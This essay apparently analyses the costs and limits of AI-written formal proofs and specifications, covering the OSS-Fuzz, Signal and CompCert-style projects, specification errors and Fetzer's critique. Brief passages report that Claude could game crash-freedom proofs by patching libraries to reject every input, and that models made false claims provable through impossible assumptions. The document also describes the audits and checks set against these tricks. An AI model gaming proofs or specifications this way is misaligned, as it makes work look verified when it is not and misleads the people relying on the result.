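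AI is also reducing the cost of writing specifications. *Specula* (2026) used AI to write formal models of 48 systems and search them for bugs, at a median cost of $57 per system. *SpecAgent* (2026) reports about $0.62 in model fees to generate the specifications that a verification tool needs. By comparison, specifying and verifying one parser by hand took five months.

But someone still has to judge whether an AI-written specification is right. Benjamin Congdon (2025), in *The Coming Need for Formal Specification*, argues that reviewing one is useless unless the reviewer knows the proof system well enough to find flaws in the specification. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) is enthusiastic about the economics of AI-written proofs, but it similarly argues that AI has lowered the cost of producing candidate proofs without, by itself, reducing the work needed to trust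 them.

The limit on savings matters least for proofs that shared libraries won't crash, because these can reuse much the same specification from one library to the next. It matters most for proofs that ordinary business software does what it is meant to do, since each program needs a largely new specification.

### What the sceptics dispute

Few sceptics now argue that `P` will stay high. Most of their objections concern the other four terms.

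Tolmach and Klaus expect `S` to become the bottleneck as proofs get cheaper. If the specification in the example took a full person-year, the total would rise to $250,000 even with the AI-written proof, and the company would again do better without the proof. In an online discussion of Kleppmann's post, the commenter bkettle argues that proof works best when the code is much more complicated than its specification, as in cryptography. Everyday code in a high-level language is already close to a specification, so restating it as one gains little.

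De Moura proposes to address the specification problem by writing a slow program that is obviously correct, letting AI write a fast one, and proving the two equivalent. This works well for compression or cryptography. It helps much less with a payroll system, where the simple program may be the one the company already runs and the hard part is getting the pay rules right.

De Millo and colleagues raised an objection in 1979 that concerns upkeep, `U`. Donaldson cites the seL4 kernel, where adding one feature required about a person-year of re-verification. At the salary assumed above, one such change would cost as much as the proof saves in five years. He also reports that engineers at Amazon's cloud business saw Dafny proofs fail after small, seemingly unrelated edits, and that these failures sometimes delayed releases. But he thinks the objection is weakening, because language models are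 good at repairing proofs.

Four of the 29 practitioners interviewed for *Toward Practical Deductive Verification* (2025) brought up proof maintenance, and the study concludes that verification suits code that changes little. Ten brought up costs and benefits, and one of them called verification "ridiculously expensive". The study predates most of the fall in proof costs, so the complaint about expense is probably more outdated than the one about changing code.

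Other critics doubt that `r` is as large as it looks, because a proof covers only a model of the world. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds argues that after proving a system safe relative to a world model, someone must still show that the model matches reality. He maintains Hypothesis, a library for property-based testing, which checks a stated rule on many generated inputs. He mainly criticizes proposals to prove AI models safe, and he broadly supports using AI to write verified software.

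Galois makes this point about ordinary software, where languages, compilers, operating systems and hardware interact in ways that are hard to model. If the proof in the example prevented one third of the remaining loss instead of two thirds, its value would fall to $100,000, just below its cost.

Better testing that halved `L` would have the same effect. Donaldson moved to fuzzing because it "just works", finding bugs that developers care about in projects with millions of lines of code. AI is also improving testing. When researchers at Anthropic tried four ways of using language models to find logic bugs, the simplest worked best. Crash-freedom proofs do not rule out logic bugs, so AI may reduce the loss that a functional proof could prevent while also making the proof cheaper.

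Clark Barrett, a co-founder of &Truth, replies in Latent Space's article that testers never know whether they have found every bug. He has a product to sell, but he is right that addressing this uncertainty is the main advantage of proof, especially against attackers.

In many programs, a missed bug does little damage. Hillel Wayne, in *Why Don't People Use Formal Methods?*, found that programmers mostly explained the lack of interest with answers like "its too expensive" and "website isn't airplane". He thought these answers were partly true but explained little.

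Kleppmann acknowledges that users bear much of the cost of bugs, so the `L` that a developer considers may be much smaller than the total loss. If the company in the example bore only a quarter of the loss, the proof would be worth $50,000 to it, less than the specification alone would cost. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* adds that people may not adopt verified code even when it exists. Kleppmann suspects that culture will soon hold verification back more than technology does, but a company that bears so little of the loss would save money by shipping without a proof, however well its engineers understood the benefits.

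## What AI-written proofs of real software have covered and cost

That problem did not arise for the largest AI-written proofs so far, because AI developers paid to verify other people's code. Anthropic and Theorem took their libraries from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that continuously fuzzes open-source software. Google DeepMind chose the library that encrypts messages in Signal. Neither team had to show that a proof would save the maintainers money, so these projects are better evidence of what AI can prove than of whether anyone will pay for proofs.

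### From a fuzz test to a theorem

Libraries in OSS-Fuzz already have fuzz-test entry points, and Anthropic and Theorem used these in place of specifications. Lim, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-QED*, describe the procedure:

1. A compiler combines the library and one entry point into a single program for RISC-V, a processor design with a fairly simple instruction set. The program is statically linked, which means that it contains all the code it needs and loads nothing else when it runs.
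2. For C and C++, the compiler also inserts checks that stop the program when it makes an invalid memory access or does something the language leaves undefined. Without these checks such an error could pass silently, and a proof that the program never crashes would miss it.
3. A tool combines the machine code with Theorem's formal models of RISC-V and of a Linux process, and generates the theorem that this program never crashes. Nobody writes any part of the theorem by hand.
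4. Claude writes a proof in Rocq, and Rocq's kernel accepts or rejects it.
5. If the entry point can reach a bug, the theorem is false and has no proof. Claude then patches the library, the tool generates a new theorem for the patched program, and Claude proves that one.

In words, the theorem for each entry point is:

```
for every input shorter than 64 MB,
for every memory layout and every reply the modelled Linux can give:
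    the program ends with a normal exit,
    with no memory error and no failed assertion
```

The theorem is slightly stronger than crash-freedom because it also requires the program to finish. The number of inputs shorter than 64 MB has more than 150 million digits, so fuzzing could only ever try a negligible share of them. Anyone who wants a limit higher than 64 MB can change the setting, generate a new theorem and repeat the proof.

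The work found hundreds of bugs. Some need an input of tens of megabytes, which fuzzing is unlikely to generate. The Russian technology site OpenNET (2026), in *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI*, mentions a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library for reading XML files, as well as logic errors.

Claude could easily cheat by patching a library to reject every input. The library would then never crash, and Rocq would accept a valid proof of that even though the library was useless. Anthropic and Theorem therefore penalised patches, gave extra credit for proving which inputs a patch affects, and logged and audited every patch. This part of the result depends on their audits, not on the proof checker.

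To accept the theorem itself, people have to trust the entry point, the models of RISC-V and Linux, Rocq, and the computer that runs Rocq.

Some of the theorems also cover more than crashes. Many entry points contain a check, for example that compressing data and then decompressing it returns the original, and stop with an error if the check fails. Although these checks were written for fuzz testing, they also serve as part of a specification. Proving that the entry point in this example never fails also proves that the round trip works for every input under the limit.

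### What one entry point leaves out

Lim and colleagues, who have worked on fuzzing for a decade, think a fuzz test makes a poor specification. People write fuzz tests to push random bytes through a library quickly, so a test usually makes one fixed sequence of calls, and a proof against it covers only that sequence.

They illustrate this with a small library that they wrote for the purpose. A program opens some data, reads it in pieces and closes it. In the reading function below, `cap` is the length of the data and `pos` is how far the reading has got:

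```
read(h, buffer, len):
    if h.pos ≥ h.cap:   return 0
    if len > h.cap:     len = h.cap
    copy len bytes, starting at h.data + h.pos, into buffer
    h.pos = h.pos + len
```

The third line is wrong. It should limit `len` to the bytes that remain, `h.cap − h.pos`. The fuzz test opens the data, reads once and closes it, so `pos` is 0 when it reads. The wrong limit then equals the right one, and the theorem is true. If a program reads 40 bytes twice from data that is 64 bytes long, the second copy runs from byte 40 to byte 80, 16 bytes past the end. The function is meant for reading in pieces, so the bug is in the library, and the proof would not reveal it.

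The example is invented, so it doesn't show how many of the 123 libraries contain such a bug. But it shows that calling a library "verified" would overstate the result, because the proof covers only 239 ways of using these libraries, one for each entry point.

Lim and colleagues propose to replace the fuzz test with a program that reads its input as a sequence of library calls, in any order and number the library permits. The rest of the procedure could stay the same. They have published such programs for 29 libraries as open challenges. They expect these to be harder to prove because a proof must cover arbitrarily long sequences of calls and any state the library keeps between them.

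### Signal's encryption at machine-code level

DeepMind's system, AlphaProof Code, aimed at the top of the ladder of guarantees. Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaProof Code*, describe proofs about `libsignal`, the reference implementation of Signal's protocol, in the machine code of 64-bit ARM processors, the kind in most phones. The proofs cover the handshake, in which two devices agree on a secret key, and the "Triple Ratchet", which keeps replacing keys as the conversation goes on. They establish four properties:

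- Handshake secrecy: an outsider cannot learn the key that the two devices agree on.
- Authentication: each side is really talking to the person it takes the other to be.
- Forward secrecy: someone who steals today's keys cannot read earlier messages.
- Post-compromise security: after a theft, the conversation becomes private again once the devices have replaced their keys.

All four properties concern what an attacker can do, so proving them requires a model of the attacker as well as of the processor. A coding mistake can break these properties in an implementation even if the protocol's design has them. According to Chaudhuri and colleagues, these are the first proofs to connect such guarantees to the unmodified code of a widely used implementation.

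People took part mainly at the beginning, when they guided an agent in drafting the specifications in Lean and then approved them. A team of other agents then searched for proofs without supervision. The system accepted a proof only if Lean's kernel had checked it against the approved specification, so an agent that got stuck could not weaken the statement to make its task easier.

The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, which rest on about 26,000 trusted lines of specifications and processor model. Kohli and Chaudhuri, in the announcement published the same day, give "over three million lines", presumably because they counted differently. By the larger figure, there are 250 lines of proof for each trusted line. People need to read only the trusted lines, but those are still three times the length of the seL4 kernel.

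In a German news report also titled *AlphaProof Code*, Schock (2026) adds that the work took four weeks, that about 1% of the code base went to people for review, and that Signal's staff commented on the method. The team also put two old bugs back into the code and tried the system on them.

Like the OSS-Fuzz proofs, these proofs cover a small program that calls the library. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) points out that the program handles only one-to-one sessions and messages. The proofs therefore don't cover group conversations or the rest of `libsignal`.

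### Compression, cryptography and ordinary PCs

Anthropic and DeepMind verified existing programs, while AI wrote both the lean-zip program and its proof. Lean is a programming language as well as a proof assistant, so lean-zip's round-trip theorem (decompressing returns the original data) can refer to the program directly, without a model of a processor. But users have to trust Lean's compiler and its runtime, the support code that every Lean program needs. The runtime later turned out to have a flaw.

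The round trip also doesn't guarantee that other programs can read the compressed files, which requires the compressor to follow the published format. OpenNET reports that Claude proved that the Linux kernel's copy of zlib follows the format's standard, RFC 1950.

Verified Garbage is an experimental cryptography library, written entirely by language models and released at the end of November 2026. Its developers have long maintained widely used cryptographic libraries. The models wrote each algorithm in assembly language, a readable form of machine code, for six processor families. They then proved in Lean that the code matches its specification and that its running time doesn't depend on secrets. The library covers every algorithm that the Python package `cryptography` uses.

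Programmers usually avoid writing so much assembly because it is hard to review. Verified Garbage (2026) argues that models can "run wild" with optimisations because a proof covers every change, so people never have to read the resulting code. People do still have to read the specifications of the algorithms and processors, which AI also wrote.

The security company Zellic and its partner V12 targeted a gap in the OSS-Fuzz proofs, which cover RISC-V programs built with musl, a compact version of the C standard library. Leip quotes Anthropic's caveat that "most people run these libraries on x86 or ARM", with a different C library, glibc, which programs load when they start.

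That difference makes proofs much longer. Even a very simple program on x86, the processor family in most PCs, runs about ten times as many distinct instructions before it reaches its first line. For example, musl's RISC-V version of the function that compares two pieces of text has 14 instructions and 4 jumps. The version glibc selected on Zellic's test machine has 316 instructions and 45 jumps because it is tuned for speed on recent processors.

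Zellic started in mid-September 2026 and published its proof on October 30. The proof covers one program and allows it to crash during glibc's start-up, before the program's own code runs. The program is still statically linked and single-threaded. Zellic has therefore shown that proofs of this kind are possible on ordinary PCs, but it has so far published far less than Anthropic and Theorem have for RISC-V.

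### What the proofs cost

*Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) reports that the accepted OSS-Fuzz proofs total about 180 million lines. A typical proof has 600,000 lines for a program with 18,000 instructions, or about 33 lines per instruction.

The length of the proof depends little on the size of the library. The proof for one entry point of cJSON, a parser of 391 lines, has about 630,000 lines, and only about a tenth of them concern cJSON. The theorem is about the whole executable, so the proof must also cover the C library code that starts the program, allocates memory and shuts the program down. Much of that code is the same in other programs. If Claude could reuse all of the proof that isn't about cJSON, another library of the same size would need only about a tenth as much new proof. Lim and colleagues list such reuse and the number of tokens each proof takes among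 the things that still need work.

Keles writes that Claude produced a billion lines of Rocq for the project. If that is right, more than four fifths of those lines never became part of an accepted proof. A billion lines for 239 entry points is about 4.2 million lines each. At ten tokens per line, which is a guess, and the $50 per million tokens used earlier, writing them would cost roughly $2,100 per entry point. The real cost could be several times higher, because this estimate leaves out everything Claude had to read, including its own failed proofs and Rocq's error messages.

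*Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026) estimates that verifying cryptographic code costs an average of a few dollars per line of Rust, with large differences between algorithms and models. Agents wrote 125,000 lines of proof for some 5,100 theorems. At the pace of the seL4 kernel's verification and a salary of $200,000, a line of C cost over $400 to verify, so the cost has fallen roughly a hundredfold. This comparison is crude because a kernel is harder to verify than most cryptographic code, and the estimate may cover only the agents' work, not the time people spent on specifications.

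The small teaching operating system xv6 is a closer match for seL4. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) reports that agents wrote about 1.27 million lines of Rocq for the xv6 kernel in 102 days. The project also produced 165,505 lines of design notes, so the work involved much planning besides the proofs.

| Program | Who wrote the proof | Lines of proof | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
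| seL4 kernel | Specialists | 200,000 | 20 person-years |
| One stage of CertiRocq | Claude, with hints | 7,800 | About 4 days |
| xv6 kernel | Agents | 1.27 million | 102 days |
| Signal, one-to-one messaging | Agents, after people approved the specifications | 6.5 million | 4 weeks |

The line counts don't measure progress, because agents write longer proofs than people do and a proof about machine code is longer than one about source code. The last column is more informative, although it compares working time for people with calendar time for agents, many of which can run at once.

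Theorem has found that proving speed doubles about every two months, which would make it 64 times as fast after a year. But Theorem sells verification, and the trend must be short because the models only became good at this in late 2025. Even much slower improvement would soon make the proof the smallest cost of producing code like this.

### Why these programs were good candidates

In nearly every case, someone had decided what to prove before the project began. The OSS-Fuzz libraries had their fuzz tests, zlib had a published format, and the algorithms in Verified Garbage have standard definitions. Cryptographers had defined forward secrecy long before DeepMind proved it for Signal. The code's purpose is also unusually stable. A compression library may get faster, but it will still have to return the original data.

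Every project involved experts, though in different amounts. Theorem's models of RISC-V and Linux took specialist knowledge to build, but the same models then worked for all 123 libraries, whose developers had to add nothing. DeepMind's model of ARM processors can also be reused for other programs, but its specification of Signal cannot. An approach that needs experts only once will spread much faster than one that needs them again for each program, and so far only the crash-freedom proofs clearly need them just once.

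Smaller projects also needed people. *Agent-Driven Verification of Memory Safety for liblzma Decoder Components with VST* (2026) describes proofs about parts of another compression library. Agents finished the proofs of 22 theorems and needed 1,595 sessions for the function `lzma_decode` alone, while people made the final decisions about the models and specifications.

None of these programs resembles a payroll system or a booking site. The projects give good support to the modest forecast about shared libraries and some support to the one about critical components. They give almost no support to the forecast that most software will have functional proofs, because none of them required finding out what a customer wanted.

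### When the code changes

A machine-code proof applies to one exact sequence of bytes. A one-line fix to the source changes those bytes, and a new compiler version may change them even if the source stays the same. The old theorem is still true, but it describes a program that people no longer run. A proof about source code still holds when the compiler changes, but applying it to the compiled program requires trusting the compiler.

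People have long complained about such breakage, and Lean (2026), in a slide presentation about the project's history, names it as the weakness of proving whole programs with an automatic solver. People who wrote proofs by hand tried to limit it by structuring them so that a change in the code would break as little of the proof as possible. The seL4 team called this "proof engineering".

Langley (2026), in *We have proof automation now*, thinks AI may make much of this craft unnecessary. Once the statement is right, any proof will do, however ugly, and if a change breaks it, an agent can write another. He sees memory as the one remaining limit, because a sufficiently complicated proof can make the checker use vast amounts of it.

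The projects so far support him where the code changes but the statement being proved stays the same. Claude had to re-prove an OSS-Fuzz library after every patch. The agents behind lean-zip and Verified Garbage constantly rewrite code to make it faster, and each new version has to meet the old specification. Agents can also move a proof to another proof assistant. *CompCert4Lean* (2026) describes how they ported the CompCert compiler from Rocq to Lean in six weeks.

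Updating a proof is harder when the specification has to change too, as it does whenever a program gains a feature. In the liblzma project, agents updated the existing proofs to match revised specifications, but only after people had approved the revisions. This division of labour is promising but has had little time to be tested, since most of these projects are only months old. Nobody has yet kept an AI-written proof up to date through years of ordinary development.

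A proof about a separate copy of a program can go out of date without anyone noticing. In *Formalizing CPython*, Andrews and Zhang (2026) had Claude copy 4,071 functions of CPython, the program that runs almost all Python code, line by line into Lean. Claude tested each copy against the real program on tens of thousands of inputs and then proved theorems about the copy. The work led to 418 bug reports, about 55 of which concern crashes or corrupted memory. But if CPython's developers change a function, Lean will still accept the proof about the old copy, and only new tests would show that the two differ. With a proof about machine code, comparing bytes is enough to detect that the program has changed.

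The cost of upkeep depends largely on how much of each proof can be reused. The company in the earlier example paid $10,000 for an AI-written proof that was worth $200,000 to it over five years. If it releases a new version four times a year and has to prove each one from scratch, it will spend $200,000 on proofs over that time, which cancels the benefit. If nine tenths of each proof carries over, it will spend $20,000.

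Urgent security fixes are a problem at either price. When attackers are already using a flaw, no sensible maintainer will delay the patch until an agent finishes the new proof. So libraries that normally ship with a proof will sometimes ship without one when their users are most worried about them.

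## The cost of writing and checking specifications

An agent can prove an urgent fix correct a few days after its release, as long as the formal specification hasn't changed. But much business software has never had one. Its owners know roughly what it should do, disagree about the details, and settle many of them only when a customer complains. Easier proofs don't help a company that can't say what it wants proved. This is the most serious objection to the forecast that most software will have functional proofs.

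Galois' *Specifications Don't Exist* compares a compiler with a web browser. People have already verified one compiler, so verifying all of GCC, a much larger one, would be absurdly expensive but possible. Nobody knows how to verify a web browser at any price, because nobody can say precisely what a browser is. Galois expects that once proofs are cheap, people will quickly verify every compiler and operating-system kernel and then get stuck, because even Claude can't tell them what they should want software to do.

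When the company asks clients for a specification, some hand over two slides and others 7,000 pages of loosely structured prose. If the system doesn't match the specification, the client says that the difference doesn't matter, or that the team changed that part six months ago. Writing a formal specification with clients is no easier, because they often haven't thought about the situations they have to make decisions about. People often find out what they want from a program by using a first version of it, so this needn't be carelessness.

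### How a sorting function can meet its specification and be useless

Even when everybody agrees what a program should do, it is easy to write down something else. Suppose a function takes a list of numbers `a` and returns a sorted list `r`. A natural first specification is:

```
after:   r[i] ≤ r[j] whenever 0 ≤ i ≤ j < length of r
```

This requires the output to be in order, which is what most people mean by sorting. But a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it, since an empty list has no entries out of order. The proof would be valid and the program worthless. Adding requirements one at a time helps less than one might expect. For the input 3, 1, 1:

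| The specification requires the output to | A wrong output it still allows |
|---|---|
| be in order | the empty list |
| also be as long as the input | 0, 0, 0 |
| also contain only values from the input | 1, 1, 1 |
| also contain every value from the input | 1, 3, 3 |
| be in order and contain each value as often as the input does | none |

The last row replaces the three repairs before it, because it implies all of them:

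```
after:   r[i] ≤ r[j] whenever 0 ≤ i ≤ j < length of r, and
         every value v occurs in r exactly as often as in a
```

When the program sorts plain numbers, exactly one output list meets this specification. If it sorts customers by surname, two customers called Smith can appear in either order, and some other part of the system may rely on the order they had before. The specification also has to define alphabetical order, because Swedish puts Ö after Z, while German dictionaries file it with O. A formula can express either rule, but somebody has to know who will read the list to choose the right one.

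Business rules fail in the same way. *Formal Verification for AI-Generated Java* (Eisele, 2026) starts with the rule that a shop's stock never becomes negative. A reservation function that refuses every request satisfies this rule, so Eisele also requires that customers can reserve available stock, that each successful reservation uses one item, and that two customers can't both get the last one. The original rule is itself wrong for some businesses, such as airlines, which deliberately sell more seats than they have.

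### Which software is cheap to specify

According to Galois, the most useful specifications tend to be mathematically simple and easy to reason about. They describe what happens at a clear boundary, designers and users agree on them, and they change little when the program changes. The best-known successes of verification, such as compilers, cryptographic libraries, parsers and small kernels, fit this description. In practice, the cost depends mostly on how many new decisions somebody has to make for each program:

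| What to specify | Where the specification comes from | What people still have to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Crash-freedom | The same statement for every program | Which entry points and input sizes to cover |
| A round trip, such as compressing and decompressing | One line that requires the original back | How small and how fast the result should be |
| A fast version of a slow program | The slow program | Whether the slow program is right |
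| Code that follows a published standard | The standard | What to do where the standard is vague or others ignore it |
| A distributed database | Research papers, documentation and the code's history | Where this product departs from the textbook |
| Business rules | Laws, contracts, managers and the existing program | Most exceptions, and again after each change |
| User interfaces and whatever people judge by taste | Guidelines and users' reactions | Nearly everything |

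A published standard is less helpful if programs don't follow it. PDF has a well-maintained standard, but users blame their PDF reader when a file won't open, so every reader repairs faulty files, each in a slightly different way. The company Galois could not classify most files in one large collection as clearly good or clearly bad. It spent several years on a formal specification of PDF, but the result differs from what real readers do and doesn't settle what they should do.

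Nobody seems to have counted how much code belongs in each row. Based on its experience with clients, Galois calls the systems that are naturally easy to specify "a tiny and very unrepresentative niche". The survey of data-processing organisations that Richard Hill cited in 1979 also supports this, since it found that enhancements for users took more time than fixing bugs. A reasonable guess is that less than a tenth of all code has a functional specification that would be easy to write.

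That share would be much larger if it were measured by how often code runs instead of how much of it people write. A payroll system and a booking site may have no rules in common, but both rely on the same few encryption, compression and database programs. *It's the Specification, Stupid!*, an opinion article in Communications of the ACM, estimates that 8 to 10 reusable specifications of such components would take 100 to 120 person-years. At $200,000 per person-year, that comes to $20–24 million, which is little for software that so many people use. But each specification would take 10 to 15 person-years, and no payroll department would put that much work into specifying its own program.

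### What happens when AI writes the specification

AI can make the first draft of a specification much less work. Tolmach and Klaus, who work at the verification company Runtime Verification, warn that such a draft can be wrong in two ways that a proof checker can't detect. If AI rewrites a program in a formal language and proves theorems about the rewritten version, that version may not match the real code. The theorem may also fail to express what people wanted, for example because it proves too little or assumes something that can never happen.

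*SysMoBench*, by Cheng, Tang and colleagues, tests for the first kind of error. Language models receive the code of eleven real systems and must describe them in TLA+, a formal language for systems in which many things happen at once. Experts need months or years to write one such description. The benchmark records steps that the real system takes and checks whether the description allows them. In a 2026 article for SIGOPS, an association of operating-systems researchers, the team reported that leading models scored nearly 100% on syntax but averaged about 46% on conformance to the code and 41% on the properties the system should have.

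The models often described the textbook version of a protocol instead of the actual program. When asked to describe Etcd, a distributed database, Claude largely reproduced the appendix of the paper on Raft, the protocol Etcd uses. In Claude's description of ZooKeeper, which coordinates groups of servers, each server kept all the votes it had received. In the real code, a new vote from a server replaces that server's previous vote.

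Agents that can read the whole code base and run tools do far better, and *Specula*, by members of the same team, gets a perfect score on this benchmark. It found 249 bugs and reproduced all of them in the real code. Developers have so far confirmed 68 of the 89 bugs that the team reported.

*Specula* can also recover some of what developers intended. Raft requires a majority of servers to store an entry permanently before any of them reports it as committed. MongoDB, another database, can report an entry as committed while the servers hold it only in memory, which is faster. The agents could tell this was deliberate because the developers had recorded the decision in the code's revision history, so the agents wrote a weaker rule instead of reporting a bug.

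The second kind of error, a theorem that doesn't match what people meant, is harder to measure. In *Verus-SpecGym*, Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues (2026) had models write specifications for 581 problems from the programming-contest site Codeforces. They turned each specification into a program that accepts or rejects answers, then ran it on correct and incorrect ones. Some of the tests came from contestants trying to break each other's solutions. Gemini 3.1 Pro got 77.8% of the specifications right, and two other leading models got 51–58%.

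Some specifications rejected valid inputs or correct answers, and others accepted wrong ones. Agarwal and colleagues illustrate this with a binary search that has to return the first position of a value. One faulty specification accepts any position, like the one given earlier. A model that can write a program also can't always specify it correctly. GPT-5.3 Codex wrote correct Python code for 153 of the 187 problems it had specified incorrectly.

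Newer models make fewer mistakes, at least in mathematics. In *Beyond Compilation*, Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026) asked AI systems to translate 227 statements from university textbooks into Lean. An agent based on GPT-5.2 produced valid Lean for 87.2% of the statements, but two AI judges accepted the translations of only 57.7% as faithful. (Tolmach and Klaus cite 89.5% and 60.5%, from an earlier version of the study.) Human reviewers confirmed real errors in about four fifths of the valid translations that the judges rejected.

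One of the judges accepted 83% of the translations that GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 each produced in a single attempt without tools. When Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol reviewed the 54 rejected translations, they found real errors in only four, although Opus was partly reviewing its own work. These models may have seen the textbooks in training, and a textbook theorem is much more precise than a customer's request. Even so, studies of older models probably overstate how often current AI mistranslates a clear statement.

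*VerusEval* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examined some 7,000 AI-written specifications whose programs the Rust verification tool Verus had accepted. Only 42.3% passed three further checks. Many of the failures were inconclusive, but for about a quarter of the accepted specifications the checks found definite evidence of a flaw, usually a concrete counterexample. One specification was for a program that returns the shortest list in a collection. It required the right length but not that the list come from the collection, so given the lists [1, 2] and [3], it allowed the answer [9]. This is the same mistake as in the sorting example. Wang and colleagues also identified 61 of the benchmark's own reference specifications as suspicious and judged 36 of them likely to be defective.

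Clear requirements don't help if the AI changes them to suit the code. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) tested models on faulty programs and found that they wrote a valid specification matching the requirements for only about a quarter of them. Specifications that wrongly allowed a faulty program did so more often because the code had misled the model than because the model had written too weak a condition. If the same AI system writes the program, the specification and the proof, it may include a bug in the specification and then prove that the program meets it.

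AI can also hide a mistake that was already in the requirements. In *FaithformBench*, Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues (2026) gave AI systems false mathematical claims to translate into Lean. One was that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51 (the right answer is 45). A model trained for such translations declared `x` to be a whole number. No whole number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, and anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false claim became provable. All four specialised models often made such changes, while general-purpose models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google made them much less often.

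### How far the replies to the objection go

Kleppmann accepts that writing the specification will become the hard part, but says it is far quicker than writing a proof by hand. This is true, but most companies never considered doing that. They will compare the cost of a specification with the cost of continuing to ship software without a proof.

A specification is much easier to check reliably than code when it is much shorter. A sorting specification can be two lines long, while a fast sorting routine can have hundreds. This advantage is large when code is long because it has to be fast, but smaller when code is long because it has to follow many rules. A full specification for payroll software, for example, has to contain all the payroll rules too. *The Specification Spectrum* argues that for messy real-world applications, the formal specification is often longer than the program and harder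 to write.

AI can also help people check a specification. Kleppmann suggests having it translate between formal and ordinary language, and thinks the risk of losing subtleties is manageable. But people can't rely on AI's judgment alone. Tests by Agarwal and colleagues showed that 191 specifications written by GPT-5.3 Codex were wrong, yet the model approved 49 of them when it judged them itself.

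Testing the specification works better. Proofs and Intuitions' *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Property-Based Testing for Validating Formal Specifications* reports that random tests found 10% of the specifications in leading benchmarks to be too weak. Wang and colleagues made 415 changes that weakened the postconditions of correct specifications, and their test cases caught 334. For descriptions of existing code, Tolmach and Klaus recommend running both the description and the code on the same generated inputs and comparing the results.

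Tests also let people who can't read logic help check a specification. Someone who doesn't understand the sorting formula can still see that 1, 1, 1 is not a sorted version of 3, 1, 1. An AI system could search for strange results that a specification allows and ask the customer about each one. Checking would then take much less work, and the search would raise questions that nobody had thought of. The customer would still have to answer them, and Galois's clients didn't know how to answer questions like these.

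The best reply is that a specification doesn't have to be complete. *Artificial Intelligence and Formal Verification Part 3* describes verification as "a ratchet", not perfection. It is possible to prove that a browser never reads memory it shouldn't without specifying everything the browser does. Galois itself cites Rust's borrow checker, the part of the compiler that rules out memory errors in ordinary Rust code.

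Partial specifications can cover business rules too. A company could prove that every payslip's net pay and deductions add up to the gross pay, without formalising 3,000 pay rates. It could also prove that the program never pays anyone twice for the same month, although that rule would need an exception for corrections. Each proof would rule out a kind of error for every employee and every month.

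But partial specifications aren't enough for the future Kleppmann hopes for, in which people no longer look at AI-written code. Ignoring the code would be safe only if the specification covered everything they cared about. Even if both of these properties were proved, the payroll program could pay everyone at the wrong rate, so somebody would still have to test it or read the code.

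## How much of a deployed system a code-level proof covers

Even a specification that covered everything people cared about would describe a mathematical model of the payroll program, while the real program runs on a physical machine. Fetzer (1988), in *Program verification*, argued that a proof about the model cannot guarantee how the machine will behave. In his view, people can prove things about an algorithm because it is a logical structure, but a running program is a chain of physical causes and effects, so they can learn how it behaves only from experience, which never gives certainty. He concluded that verification as a completely reliable method was "not even a theoretical possibility".

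### Replies to Fetzer

Three of Fetzer's critics, Bevier, Smith and Young, condensed his argument into three steps. Barwise, in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness*, reports that Fetzer found the summary reasonable, as long as the first step described what supporters of verification believed:

1. The purpose of verification is to guarantee mathematically how a program will perform.
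2. Such a guarantee is possible for algorithms, which machines cannot execute, but not for programs, which they can.
3. People therefore have little to gain and much to lose by trying to guarantee that programs are reliable.

In *Editorial Process Verification* (1989), Ardis, Basili and eight colleagues disputed the first step of Fetzer's argument. They called his article "ill-informed, irresponsible, and dangerous" and said that nobody in the field promised an absolute guarantee. Fetzer answered that Hoare had. The University at Buffalo's *Can Programs Be Verified?* quotes Hoare as writing that once people had proved the program, the compiler and the hardware correct, confidence would be "limited only by the reliability of the electronics". That is a strong claim, though it allows for physical failure. McCarthy wrote in 1989 that the goal was to eliminate testing programs on cases, so Fetzer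 had some basis for attributing such ambitions to the field.

Bevier, Smith and Young disputed the second step. They argued that if engineers describe a computer in enough detail, down to its logic gates, very little gap remains between the description and the machine. Anyone who thinks this gap is fatal to verification would have to reject physics, which also consists of theorems about models. Barwise agreed that verification is ordinary applied mathematics. A theorem about a model is informative about the world to the extent that the model is accurate, and people usually have good evidence that their models of computers are accurate.

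Fetzer's reply left little to dispute. He distinguished absolute verification, which is conclusive but applies only to abstract objects, from relative verification, which applies to physical systems but is never conclusive. He argued that nobody should pursue verification in the false belief that it can guarantee performance. In *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, Paulson (2025) thinks this argument works only against people who would stop testing altogether. He adds that testing has a worse problem of the same kind, because a driver can judge a car from a short trip, but a computer that has worked well so far might still fail disastrously under one very specific and seemingly harmless condition.

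Fetzer was right that every software proof depends on a model, but this is no reason to give up on proofs. A proof's value depends on what its model leaves out.

### The layers of one service

Suppose an accounting firm's website lets customers upload ZIP files. A program unpacks each file and saves the documents in a database that another company runs. Somebody has proved that the unpacking code returns exactly the documents the customer packed. The proof could cover the source code or all the machine code in the executable.

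| Layer | What a source-level proof assumes | What a machine-code proof changes | What no proof reaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application code | Unproved parts don't interfere with proved ones | Covers every instruction in the file | Whether the specification is what customers want |
| Libraries | Each one behaves as the proof's model of it does | Covers libraries inside the file | Whether the firm installs the proved version |
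| Compiler | It preserves the program's meaning | Removes the assumption | Nothing further, if the server runs that exact file |
| Language runtime | It manages memory correctly | Covers a runtime inside the file | Nothing further, on the same condition |
| Operating system | It responds to requests as the model allows | Little, though a separate proof can cover a small kernel | Failing disks and other devices |
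| Processor | It carries out the language's rules | Needs only a model of the instructions | Heat, wear and stray radiation |
| Configuration | The settings meet the proof's preconditions | Nothing | Whether the firm wanted those settings |
| Network | It loses or repeats messages only as the model allows | Nothing | Cut cables |
| Other services | The database does what its documentation promises | Nothing | Changes that the other company makes without notice |
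| People | Staff and customers use the program as intended | Nothing | Mistakes, fraud and stolen passwords |

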